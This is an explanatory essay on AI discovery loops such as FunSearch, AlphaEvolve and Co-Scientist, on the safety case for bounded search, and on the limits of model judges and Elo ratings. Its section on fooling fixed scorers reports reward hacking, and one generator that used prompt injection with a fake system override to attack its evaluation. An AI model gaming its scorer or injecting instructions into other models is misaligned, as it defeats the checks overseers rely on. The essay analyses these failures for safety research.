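# Language models as judges in AI discovery loops, and what they do to transparency and boundedness

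## Discovery loops with a fixed scorer, and the safety argument based on them

In an AI discovery loop, a computer proposes many possible answers to a problem, scores them, keeps the best and builds new proposals from those. Since 2023 researchers have built such loops around large language models and used them to find new mathematical objects, faster algorithms and better ways of scheduling work in data centres. A short computer program did the scoring in the early loops. Many newer loops use a language model or another trained network instead, because it is hard to write a program that measures qualities such as the novelty of a hypothesis. This change matters for safety because one argument for discovery loops assumes that anyone can read the scorer.

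### How the loop works

A generator, usually a large language model, writes candidates, which can be programs, hypotheses, proofs or partial solutions. A scorer gives each candidate a number. An archive stores the candidates with their scores and, in most systems, their parents, the earlier candidates the generator made them from. A selection rule picks some of the better candidates from the archive and returns them to the generator as material for the next round. The scorer can be a fixed scorer, which is a written program or formal check that applies the same rule throughout the run. It can also be a learned judge, which is a trained model whose output decides which candidates survive.

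Google DeepMind's FunSearch set the pattern for these loops. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe a loop in which the user supplies a scoring function and a first program, which can be trivial. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout the run. At each step, the model receives two earlier programs, sorted by score, and the header of a third, which it completes. Evaluators then run the new program and store it with its score, unless it exceeds its time or memory limit or returns something invalid, in which case they discard it.

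The cap set problem was the main test. Take all vectors of length n whose entries are 0, 1 or 2, and add them entry by entry modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a collection of these vectors in which no three different ones add up to the zero vector, and the problem is to find the largest. For n = 2 there are nine vectors and the answer is four. The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, while adding (2,2) would complete the forbidden triple (0,0), (1,1), (2,2). A scorer for this problem fits in five lines of Python:

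```python
def evaluate(points):
    for a, b, c in combinations(points, 3):
        if all((x + y + z) % 3 == 0 for x, y, z in zip(a, b, c)):
            return None        # a forbidden triple: no score
    return len(points)
```

The function checks every triple, rejects the candidate if any sums to zero, and otherwise returns the number of points. The four points above score 4. With (2,2) added, the candidate gets no score.

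FunSearch evolves a function that gives every vector a priority, rather than the list of points itself. A fixed skeleton keeps adding the highest-priority vector that completes no forbidden triple. The search starts from a constant function. If ties go to whichever vector comes first in counting order, the skeleton then collects exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s, which gives 4 points for n = 2 and 2⁸ = 256 for n = 8. The best function it found gives 512 points for n = 8, more than mathematicians had known how to get before, but only four of 140 runs reached that number.

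The rule for choosing parents is a formula too. FunSearch splits its archive into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. Within an island it groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, and picks group i with probability

P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

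where s(i) is the group's score, the sum runs over all groups j, and T is a "temperature" that falls as the island fills up and periodically resets. With two groups scoring 4 and 3, the better one wins 73% of draws at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.25. Low temperatures exploit what already works, and high ones leave room for oddities.

AlphaEvolve, the larger successor to FunSearch, runs in a loop. It samples programs from its archive, builds a prompt, asks the model for an edit, applies the edit, runs the evaluator and stores the result (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). It edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from its model, whereas FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and used millions. The user still writes the scorer, a function that maps a solution to one or more numbers, although AlphaEvolve can also use feedback written by a model.

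This has worked well where a scorer exists. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method needs 49, and no one had improved on it in that setting for 56 years. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. More recently Google DeepMind (2026) reported quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones.

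Novikov and colleagues followed good practice with a fixed scorer when they searched for a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They scored candidates in a simulator built on past workloads, then ran a held-out check, a test that plays no part in selection, on recent workloads the loop had never seen. After deployment, the rule recovered on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise have sat idle. The team preferred it to a solution from deep reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read and debug a few lines of code.

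### The argument for keeping the search outside the model

The standard worry about very capable AI concerns a single system that models the world, compares possible futures and acts to bring about the one it ranks highest. A discovery loop seems to offer much of the benefit without such a system. Its persistence and pressure towards a goal come from repetition and selection, which are handled by ordinary code outside the model. The model only has to write a plausible variation on what it receives. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model inside FunSearch uses little context about the problem and serves mainly as a source of varied programs with an occasional interesting idea. When Novikov and colleagues switched off evolution in AlphaEvolve and repeatedly gave the model the same starting program, results on both test tasks were clearly worse.

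Most of the underlying reasoning is older than these systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each performing a task, including the task of developing new services. Agents would then be one kind of product, and progress would not have to depend on them. Two of Drexler's claims apply directly to discovery loops. The first is that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so strong optimisation need not mean an open-ended goal. The second is that opaque algorithms are compatible with what Drexler calls functional transparency, in which people can control a component by restricting the information and resources that cross its boundary, even if they cannot interpret its internal workings. Drexler later used the term "open agencies" for systems whose parts have separate and visible roles.

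No single author has stated the argument in the six-part form below. It joins Drexler's bounded tasks and functional transparency to the published designs of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Transparency, in this form, consists of three properties:

- People can read the selection rule, as they can read the five lines of the cap set scorer.
- Anyone can reproduce the scores. The same candidate gets the same number on a second try. This holds for scores and does not extend to whole runs, since the generator samples at random.
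- The run leaves a record that people can trace, from a winning candidate back through its parents and their scores.

Boundedness consists of another three:

- People state the target in advance, and nothing in the loop can change it during the run.
- The run has a fixed budget of time, computation or model calls, and it ends.
- The scorer neither plans nor acts. It turns a candidate into a number and does nothing else.

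Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. A run can last several days and leave tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. In practice, the mathematicians mostly judged progress by score charts and pictures of the constructions, and few people traced this record through the code. They also repeatedly restarted experiments with a revised scorer after seeing what the old one rewarded, so the scorer was fixed within each run but people changed it between runs.

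AlphaEvolve's "search mode" reduces transparency further, because each candidate is itself a search procedure with a limited time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can. Georgiev and colleagues accept that this may make the process hard to interpret, though mathematicians can still study the final object. The scorer stays passive in this mode, but it runs programs that actively search, so the time limit matters more.

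### Objections

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, replied to Drexler that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo argues that many complex tasks do not split into separable parts. His example is the essay he was writing, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. A capable system might still contain modules, but if people must specify or even understand every interface between them, Ngo expects the system to lose to one that learns its own internal structure.

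Drexler's report takes the opposite view, that real-world tasks favour finer-grained decomposition and that high-level design breaks down into subtasks that do not resemble agents. Language models have since provided some support for both views. A single general model can now fill many narrow roles, which fits the idea of focused services, but it also puts broad ability into one system.

The objection largely doesn't apply to cap sets, because mathematicians had already defined finding a large set with a given property as a separate, clearly bounded task. Deciding which problem deserves a month of computing is not so clearly bounded. Ngo also argues that something has to choose and combine the services. This overseer would probably need world knowledge, long time horizons and planning skill, which the design was meant to avoid. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded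 services too, and that their real disagreement is about whether such a system could compete. In the AlphaEvolve study, the overseer was a mathematician. Ngo expects the pursuit of efficiency to push people out of this role, and says Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Another doubt is about the generator. In his *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report, Scott Alexander asks whether agency can really be separated from thinking, since people and animals constantly choose where to look, what to read and which part of a problem to try first. As Alexander describes it, Drexler's position is that some tasks will need broad world models and learning on the fly, but that a system with these abilities can still be a service. Generators have moved in the direction that worries Alexander. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with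 Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop whose generator is a coding agent that works autonomously in its own copy of the code and consults the archive as it goes. This generator does much more than complete one function, though selection still happens outside it.

Drexler writes that a services approach reduces but does not remove the difficulty of controlling general agents, and that such services could make dangerous agents easier to build. The argument is best read as a comparison. For a given amount of search power, a loop with these six properties should be easier to inspect and stop than a single planner. None of the objections refutes this for problems like cap sets, but they become more serious as the generator gets stronger and as machines take over choosing the targets.

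### Programs that fool a fixed scorer

The five-line cap set scorer never checks that the points are different. If a candidate lists each of the four points twice, no triple sums to zero, because two copies of a vector a and one of b sum to zero modulo 3 only when b equals a, and no point appears three times. The scorer therefore returns 8 in a space where the true maximum is 4. Deleting duplicates does not fully fix this, since (0,0) and (3,0) are unequal in Python but are the same vector modulo 3.

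Search routinely finds loopholes like this. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, but Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure, in which a program scores highly without progress towards the real goal. Some programs got falsely high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. One user reported that a program had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length", a trick that would also defeat the last line of the cap set scorer. A critique agent in the interface scans each experiment for known loopholes before it starts. The agent caught many common ones, but others still appeared during the runs.

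Georgiev and colleagues saw the same thing and trace part of it to "leaky" verifiers. A scorer may test only a finite number of points for a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never going below zero, so a candidate can break the condition between those points. The choice of test cases can also limit a result without any cheating. In another experiment, they scored programs for a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, and the resulting program was optimal on those grids but erratic on others. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which describes applying AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry, calls correctness "inseparable from the specification of the scoring function".

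A logic puzzle that Georgiev and colleagues devised fits the safety argument less well. The evolved program had to question three guards, played by cheap language models, and then open the door with the largest prize. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have earned $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the cheap models garbled the convoluted questions. After some rounds of rewording, the generator's notes included a proposal to use prompt injection (text written to override another model's instructions) and the line "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". The final version announced a fake system override that ordered each guard to tell the truth, and it earned the full $110. A program calculated the score throughout, though it relied on models to play the guards. Here the generator did reason about how its score was produced. A loop can therefore have a passive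 scorer and a readable rule and still contain a component that looks for ways around the rule.

Google treats reward hacking as an ordinary engineering problem. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a documentation page for AlphaEvolve users, lists three risks. If the score is a weighted sum, the loop may raise one easy term and neglect the rest. If breaking a constraint only incurs a penalty, a program that breaks it may still win: a raw score of 100 minus a penalty of 5 beats the 90 of a program that obeys it. And a program may exploit the evaluator itself, through rounding errors or leaked test data. The page advises users to adjust the weights, raise penalties substantially, fix random seeds and test winners on held-out data. It also advises them to scan for forbidden commands, run each program twice to see whether the answers agree, and distrust any program that finishes in microseconds,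 since it probably has the answer hard-coded. Google Cloud also recommends keeping the scoring code in a file that the model cannot see, which hides the rule from the generator but leaves it readable to people. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* adds a second agent that reviews candidates and rejects those that exploit the scorer, so a learned judge is already being used to protect a fixed one.

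A learned judge should therefore be compared with the fixed scorers that people actually write, including their flaws. Fixed scorers still have one advantage when they fail, because a flaw in a program stays the same until someone changes the code. Anyone can reproduce the exploit, fix the flaw and rescore the whole archive under the corrected rule.

### Qualities that have no short program

According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it handles only problems for which someone can devise an automated evaluator. In the natural sciences, people can simulate or automate only some experiments. FunSearch worked best when its scorer gave a graded signal of how much better one candidate was than another, so Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed the search for proofs outside its scope in 2023.

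A proposed explanation for a disease is even harder to score with a fixed function. Scientists want to know whether it is plausible, whether it is new and whether it would matter if true, and nobody has a short program that measures any of these. A scorer could use a crude substitute for novelty, such as counting the words a hypothesis shares with earlier papers, but search would probably exploit it, as it did when a program redefined the length of a list.

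Staying with fixed scorers also has a drawback, because discovery loops then speed up work on problems that already have a numerical measure of success. Alexander's review describes a similar concern from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that AI services will naturally be better at meeting objective criteria, such as clicks or profits, than vague ones, such as giving users something of real value. In Alexander's reading, Drexler's report does not discuss this point, though it fits the spirit of Drexler's concerns. Google's AI Co-Scientist, which Novikov and colleagues contrast with their own system, states both its hypotheses and the criteria for judging them in ordinary language, so a human or a machine has to read and interpret the criteria to apply them.

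## Ranking hypotheses in tournaments

Google's Co-Scientist is a discovery loop that generates scientific hypotheses and uses a language model to decide which ones advance. Its several agents are copies of Google's Gemini model, each with its own written instructions. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues), a preprint from February 2025, first described the system. *Nature* published a revised account with further experiments, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, in May 2026. Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *Co-Scientist* (2026), says the system generates, debates and evolves ideas.

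### From a research goal to feedback

A run begins with a goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The scientist can add constraints, background papers or their own ideas. Co-Scientist turns this input into a research plan that lists the scientist's preferences and the criteria for a good answer. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe.

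A generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the literature for leads, and it can also simulate a discussion among experts and take a hypothesis from its conclusion.

A reflection agent then reviews each hypothesis. It first does a quick review without a web search and rejects proposals that are plainly flawed or already familiar. In a fuller review, it looks up relevant papers. In "deep verification", the agent splits a hypothesis into the assumptions it depends on and checks them one at a time. For example, a proposal to use a certain drug against leukaemia might assume that the drug blocks a particular protein, that the cancer cells need this protein, and that a safe dose would block enough of it. If one assumption is false, the agent considers whether the hypothesis could hold without it.

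Next, a ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and keeps a rating for each. An evolution agent then writes new hypotheses based on the highly rated ones. It may combine two, simplify one, repair a weak step using the literature, or try something unlike the top-rated hypotheses. The new hypotheses are added alongside the old ones and go through review before entering the tournament, so a bad revision cannot displace a good original without beating it in matches.

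A meta-review agent then reads the reviews and match records and summarises recurring faults. Co-Scientist appends this summary to every agent's prompt for the next round. If reviews often note that proposals lack a control experiment, the generation agent's next prompt will include that criticism. Nobody retrains the model, so the system learns only through text during a run.

FunSearch's generator received only the ranking of earlier programs by score. Co-Scientist's generator also receives the reasons for the ranking, which help it correct real faults but could equally help it produce hypotheses that rank higher without being better. The ranking agent receives the feedback too, so its standard can shift during a run. A supervisor agent divides the compute and determines when to stop. The shifting standard and the supervisor's role both matter for boundedness, which a later section discusses.

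### Choosing and deciding the matches

A tournament ranks hypotheses without an absolute scale, so nobody has to define what a score of 7.3 out of 10 means. A model can read two hypotheses side by side and pick the better one, and many such choices produce a ranking.

Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. Comparing every pair would take a lot of compute, since 100 hypotheses make 4,950 pairs, so the ranking agent chooses which pairs to compare. It tends to match similar hypotheses, using a similarity map that another agent maintains, because two similar drug proposals are easier to compare than a drug and a theory about cell metabolism. It also gives priority to hypotheses near the top of the ranking and to new ones, which need matches before their ratings are informative.

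Pairing similar hypotheses can distort their ratings, though. The ratings of two families of hypotheses become comparable only through matches between the families. If there are few of these, the best member of a weak family can hold a high rating for some time because it has mostly beaten other members of that family.

For the highest-rated hypotheses, the ranking agent writes a debate of several turns in which imagined experts discuss the strengths and weaknesses of the two hypotheses in a match and reach a verdict. It compares the rest in a single turn. One model writes every part of the debate, so there is no second opinion. The extra turns let the model work through both hypotheses before it chooses, but they use more compute, which is a reason to save them for the top matches.

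In the 2026 experiments, Gottweis and colleagues found less positional bias with debate prompts than with single-turn ones. Positional bias is a tendency to favour a text because it comes first, or second, in the prompt. Designers can also cancel much of it by varying the order of the candidates. *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), which describes using Co-Scientist on a mathematical problem, reports running matches in random order and with the two candidates swapped. When the order is balanced, the bias adds noise without helping any particular candidate. Swapping does not reduce a preference for a certain style of writing, because the style stays with the hypothesis in either position.

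### The arithmetic of Elo ratings

Co-Scientist turns the results of matches into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Suppose hypothesis A has rating R(A) and hypothesis B has rating R(B). The formula for A's expected score, which is its chance of winning if there are no draws, is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400)).

After the match, A's new rating is

R(A) + K × (S(A) − E(A)),

where S(A) is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. B loses whatever A gains, and the other way round.

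Two new hypotheses, A and B, both stand at 1200, so each has an expected score of 0.5. With K set to 32 for illustration, a win gives A 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points, moving it to 1216 and B to 1184. Under the formula, A then has a 54.6% chance of winning a rematch, so it would gain only 14.5 points for a second win but lose 17.5 for a defeat. Ratings stop drifting once the expected scores match how often each side actually wins.

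If the stronger side wins a share p of the matches, the formula implies that the rating gap will settle around 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) in the long run.

| Share of matches won | Rating gap in the long run |
|---|---|
| 52% | 14 points |
| 55% | 35 points |
| 60% | 70 points |
| 65% | 108 points |
| 75% | 191 points |
| 91% | 400 points |

This calculation doesn't depend on why one side wins. If a judge prefers confident prose full of technical terms, and picks it 60% of the time when the underlying ideas are equally good, hypotheses in that style will settle about 70 points above the others. A scientist can't tell from the ratings whether a 70-point lead is due to this preference or to a better idea.

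Chance also moves ratings. With K at 32, even a settled rating fluctuates, typically by about 50 points to either side of its proper level, so a gap of 70 points between two hypotheses could easily be due to chance. Across a large pool, the effect of style is still strong. If half the hypotheses have the favoured style and all have equal merit, roughly nine in ten of those in the top tenth will have that style after many matches. The evolution agent uses these top hypotheses as parents.

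A smaller K makes ratings steadier but slower to respond. Even with K at 32, a newcomer that starts at 1200, deserves 1400 and plays opponents at that level needs about 16 matches on average to reach 1300. This matters most when a loop deletes candidates by rating, as in the run that *Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* describes. The system generated independent attempts at a solution, reviewed them and held a placement tournament. It then checked the factual claims, assumptions and logic of every attempt, held a second tournament in which the judge also saw the results of these checks, and pruned attempts whose rating fell below a threshold. With K at 32, a threshold of 1150 would put about one in six attempts of exactly average merit below it at any moment in a long tournament. The run checked every attempt before pruning any, so at least none was removed because of the placement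 tournament alone.

### Limits of a relative scale

An Elo rating measures how a hypothesis does against the others in its pool. Adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction, and even a pool of poor hypotheses has a leader. For the same reason, a rating of 1400 in one run cannot be compared with 1400 in another unless hypotheses from the two pools have been matched against each other. By contrast, a cap set's score is its size, so a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions scores 512 whatever else is in the archive.

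The formula also assumes that one number per hypothesis can explain all the results, which requires fairly consistent preferences. A judge with several criteria may not have them. It might prefer A to B because A is newer, B to C because B is easier to test, and C to A because C is more plausible. If the three start at 1200 and play each other once in that order, with K at 32, A finishes at 1198.5, B at 1200.7 and C at 1200.8. These ratings imply that each hypothesis would win about half its matches against either of the others, but the judge has a firm preference in every pair. The small differences in rating come from the order of play.

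Despite these problems, a good argument for tournaments is that repetition can turn a weak signal into a reliable ranking. If a judge picks the better of two hypotheses only 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the better one will win the majority of 25 matches about 85% of the time. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent when the same model judges every match with much the same prompt. Repetition also amplifies bias. By the same calculation, if the judge prefers a certain style 60% of the time, the hypothesis written in that style will win the majority of 25 matches about 85% of the time.

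The main caution about ranking by tournament in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, is that tournaments amplify whatever the judge already rewards. Debates, simulated reviews and Elo matches all come down to one model grading another, so a tournament can converge on false ideas that persuade the judge. The survey adds that these methods use the most computing of the approaches it compares, without adding a new kind of evidence. More matches give a better estimate of the judge's opinion, but other evidence is needed to tell whether that opinion is any good.

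### Do higher ratings mean better answers?

Gottweis and colleagues tested this most directly on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist the questions as research goals, let it generate and rate answers, and compared the ratings with the answer key. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

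That is evidence that the ratings carry information about correctness, at least for questions of this kind. The 78.4%, however, describes the whole system, not ranking alone. If nearly all the answers to a question are correct, any way of choosing among them will look good, so ranking contributes only the difference in accuracy between the top-rated answer and a typical answer to the same question. Exam questions also differ from hypotheses because somebody already knows the answers, and careful reasoning is often enough to find them. But careful reasoning about an untested drug can lead to a plausible hypothesis that is wrong because of some fact about cells that nobody has measured.

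For open research goals, the evidence is mostly the Elo ratings themselves. Across 203 goals that people had entered into the system, the best ratings rose as runs went on, so the judge tended to prefer later hypotheses to earlier ones. This would happen if the evolution agent were improving the hypotheses, but also if the generator were learning from the meta-review what the judge prefers. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the Elo rating is a self-evaluation and is not based on an independent measure of truth.

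The top rating can rise even when the hypotheses are not getting better. Each new hypothesis enters the pool with 1200 points, and winners take points from losers, so the average stays at 1200. With a K-factor of 32 and hypotheses of equal merit, the best of 10 would rate about 80 points above the average through luck, and the best of 100 about 130. To show improvement, a plot of the highest rating in a growing pool therefore needs to subtract the rise expected from chance.

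In the preprint, biomedical experts also supplied 15 research goals and their own best guesses at a solution to each. Co-Scientist's hypotheses overtook those guesses on the system's own Elo scale. Experts then judged the output for 11 of the goals, ranking Co-Scientist and three other AI models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist's mean rank of 2.36 was the best of the four. It averaged 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact on scales from 1 to 5.

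Co-Scientist's mean rank of 2.36 is close to the 2.5 that each of the four systems would average if the experts had ranked them at random. Over 11 goals, a system no better than the others would do at least this well about two times in five, so the result is compatible with a moderate advantage and with none. The ranking also compares whole systems, so even a clear win would not have shown that experts prefer Co-Scientist's high-rated hypotheses to its low-rated ones.

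Elo ratings can come from human experts instead of a model. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compare research ideas from different AI systems in pairs, and the results give each system a rating with a confidence interval. An agent called AI-Researcher, built on the model DeepSeek V3.2, rated 177 points above the same model on its own, and the two intervals did not overlap. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the experts would prefer the agent's idea in about 73% of comparisons. Experts could also mark both ideas as bad, which supplies some of the absolute judgement that plain Elo leaves out. The expert time required limits such a tournament to comparing systems, because no panel could decide all the matches in a single run of Co-Scientist.

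### Taking the judge apart

The 2026 version adds ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to see what it contributes. In one, Gottweis and colleagues gave the reviewer ideas that others had already published, which a good reviewer should score low for novelty. The reviewer gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 without web search and 2.38 with it.

So the reviewer's memory alone is a poor guide to what is new, even though the model was presumably trained on much of the literature. The experiment is also encouraging, because search adds evidence from outside the model. A scientist can open the paper that the reviewer found and check whether it contains the same idea. The score still depends on what the search finds, and the reviewer may rate an old idea as new if it is described in unfamiliar words.

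The results for overall quality are weaker. The reviews in Co-Scientist reached an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.52 to 0.65, depending on the set-up. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen item from the better group scores higher than one from the worse group, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1.

An AUC is a kind of win rate, so the Elo table can roughly convert it into a rating gap. If review scores alone decided matches, better hypotheses would settle about 108 points above worse ones at an AUC of 0.65, but only about 14 points above at 0.52. The hypothetical style preference was worth 70 points, so a stylistic bias of ordinary strength could outweigh real differences in quality at the lower end of the range. The actual matches also use debates and direct comparison, so they may separate hypotheses better than the reviews do. The GPQA result suggests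 that they can when there is a definite right answer.

### Where people and experiments came in

Co-Scientist's laboratory results are the strongest evidence that it can produce useful hypotheses. *Autonomous Research Agents* treats them as a rare case of an idea-generating system going beyond ideas that merely look new to a judge. In the leukaemia work, Co-Scientist proposed new uses for existing drugs. Oncologists reviewed 30 of the top-ranked candidates and chose five for testing. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the dish. In a second test, one of three drugs did the same.

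Four successes among eight drugs may well be worth the effort, but they cannot validate the ranking, because nobody tested the candidates at the bottom. Many compounds harm cancer cells in a dish at some dose. If three in five of the low-ranked candidates would have done so too, the tournament contributed nothing to the result. The oncologists also used their own knowledge to cut 30 candidates to five, and they might have picked equally good drugs from an unranked list.

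The sample is also very small. With three successes in five, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A proper test of the ranking would take drugs from the top and bottom of the table, hide the ratings from the people running the assays, and compare the two groups' success rates. It would need about 42 drugs in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 30%. That is a lot of laboratory work for a single disease, though screening facilities routinely test far more compounds.

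*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper about how to match scientific claims to evidence, concludes that results like these support the claim that Co-Scientist generated candidates that received laboratory support in settings guided by experts. The tests used cells in a dish, so they don't show whether the candidates would help patients, and they don't cover candidates that the experts passed over. The experts' role was intended, and according to Nature Asia (2026), Google's team and the team behind Robin, a similar system, both stress that a scientist would always be in the loop.

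Researchers at Imperial College London ran a different kind of test, asking Co-Scientist why certain pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria turn up in so many bacterial species. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that they pick up tails from different viruses and so reach new hosts, which matched a finding the researchers had confirmed but not yet published. As evidence about ranking, this case has one advantage over the leukaemia tests, because the right answer was settled before the system ranked anything. But it is only one case, and a random order would also put the right hypothesis first some of the time. Testing the system on a few dozen unpublished findings of this sort, with a full ranked list for each, would be a fairly inexpensive way to find out how often the tournament ranks the right hypothesis first.

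*DeepQuest* (2026), which describes a system that proposes hypotheses about Alzheimer's disease, compares the system's ten best-ranked hypotheses with the full set. Three language models from different companies scored both, and all three gave the top ten a higher average score. The paper calls this descriptive evidence and says it does not independently validate the ranking, since the top ten are also part of the full set. The reviewers were also language models, so their agreement about which hypotheses look good could come from a preference they all share.

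Later work on Co-Scientist has tested its finished products and predictions, but has not compared the outcomes of high-rated and low-rated hypotheses. Schmidgall (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, reports on a version that helps carry out research as well as propose it. It designed recipes that a laboratory used to grow single-layer sheets of three semiconductors on the first attempt. It also predicted how engineered bacteria would spread across a plate, and the predictions agreed with unpublished measurements. In another study, 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of papers that the system had produced from start to finish, and found that its reliability modules reduced invented claims and plagiarism.

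How much this matters depends on how people use the ratings. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) separates the signal that steers a search from the evidence that certifies a discovery. According to the paper, Elo can steer the search, but certification needs something the search could not adapt to, such as a hidden test, a replication or a physical experiment. Steering is easier. If one in ten hypotheses would succeed in the laboratory, and the tournament raises that to one in five among the hypotheses it recommends, scientists will on average need half as many experiments for each success, even though four in five recommendations still fail. The paper adds that steering works only if the ratings predict later success to some extent. For Co-Scientist, the main evidence of that comes from exam questions, and for drugs it would require the experiment with both high-ranked and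 low-ranked candidates.

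## Language-model scores as the fitness function

Co-Scientist compares hypotheses in pairs. A simpler design keeps the evolutionary loop of FunSearch or AlphaEvolve and changes only the fitness function, which scores candidates so the loop can select among them. A language model reads and grades each candidate, instead of a program calculating its score.

In an older version of this idea, called interactive evolutionary computation, a person looked at each generation of drawings or simulated creatures and picked the parents of the next, which was slow and expensive. Bradley and colleagues gave this job to a language model in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), using a loop that evolved short texts such as stories and poems. The model judged each text's quality and sorted the texts by features such as genre, so that the loop could archive the best of each kind. More recently,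 *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) describes evolving virtual creatures to fit verbal descriptions, using a model that reads both images and text to judge them.

### How a grade steers the search

The designer of such a loop has to decide what the judge sees. A judge of charts, for example, can read the plotting code or look at the finished picture. The code may reveal that the data are made up, and the picture shows whether the labels overlap. If the generator also writes a description of its program, a judge that reads it may grade the description instead of the program.

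Ordinary code then turns the judge's answer into a number. It can extract a mark out of ten, or count how many items on a checklist the judge ticked. For a yes-or-no question, it can use the probabilities the model gives to each answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Some loops need no overall score. The system in *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), which evolves art, mostly prompts its model to choose between two images, and keeps the model's reasons as part of the artwork.

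Most judges also write comments, which the loop can put into the generator's next prompt, as Co-Scientist does with its summary of reviews. A comment such as "the vertical axis has no unit" identifies what to change in a chart that a score of 0.5 would only mark as mediocre, which makes mutation closer to repair than to random variation.

A judge's score can be the whole fitness score or one term in a weighted sum with a program's score. A judge can also have no part in selection and only write comments for the generator.

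### MADE, where the judge supplies the whole score

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) present MADE (Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution) in *Evolution without an Oracle*. They expected a model's grade for a whole task ("is this a good chart?") to vary too much to guide a search, so MADE first splits the task into specific requirements.

A decomposer agent turns the user's request into a list of k requirements. For a chart of monthly rainfall in two cities, these might be that it is a line chart, that both cities appear, that the vertical axis is in millimetres, and that there is a title. A creator agent writes an initial population of candidates. The system runs each candidate's code to get the chart, and drops any that fail to run. A judge agent then marks each requirement 1 or 0 and writes comments on what is wrong. The fitness is the share of requirements met:

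g(v) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)/k.

A chart with the right lines and both cities but no unit or title scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The higher-scoring half of the population become parents, and the creator revises each parent using the judge's comments on it. The best candidates also pass unchanged into the next generation. The loop stops when a candidate meets every requirement or the loop reaches its generation limit.

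This fitness function is easy to read but coarse. Four requirements allow only five different scores, so ties are common. The function also weights every requirement equally, so a missing title lowers the score as much as a missing city.

In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues evolved a population of four for three rounds. The creator was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the judge was the stronger GPT-4o. They used four benchmarks. DevAI consists of software projects, BigGen tests abilities such as planning and reasoning, InfoBench consists of instructions with many constraints, and MatPlotBench requires code that reproduces a reference chart. The baselines for DevAI were three software-writing agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands. For the other benchmarks, the baseline was a single answer from a model working alone.

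| Benchmark | Measure | Best baseline | MADE | Who gave the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI | Requirements met, if their prerequisites were too | 39.9% | 61.9% | Not stated |
| InfoBench (hard set) | Answers meeting every constraint | 72% | 95% | Not stated |
| BigGen | Average score from 1 to 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 | MADE's judge |
| MatPlotBench | Similarity to the reference, 0 to 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 | MADE's judge |

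The final evaluation was therefore not independent for BigGen and MatPlotBench. The loop selected candidates that the judge scored highly, and the same judge then scored them in the final evaluation. As with Co-Scientist's rising Elo ratings, the gain from 4.28 to 4.90 may reflect better answers or only a closer fit to the judge's scoring. Zhao and colleagues do not say who or what checked the requirements for DevAI and InfoBench, so those evaluations may or may not have been independent.

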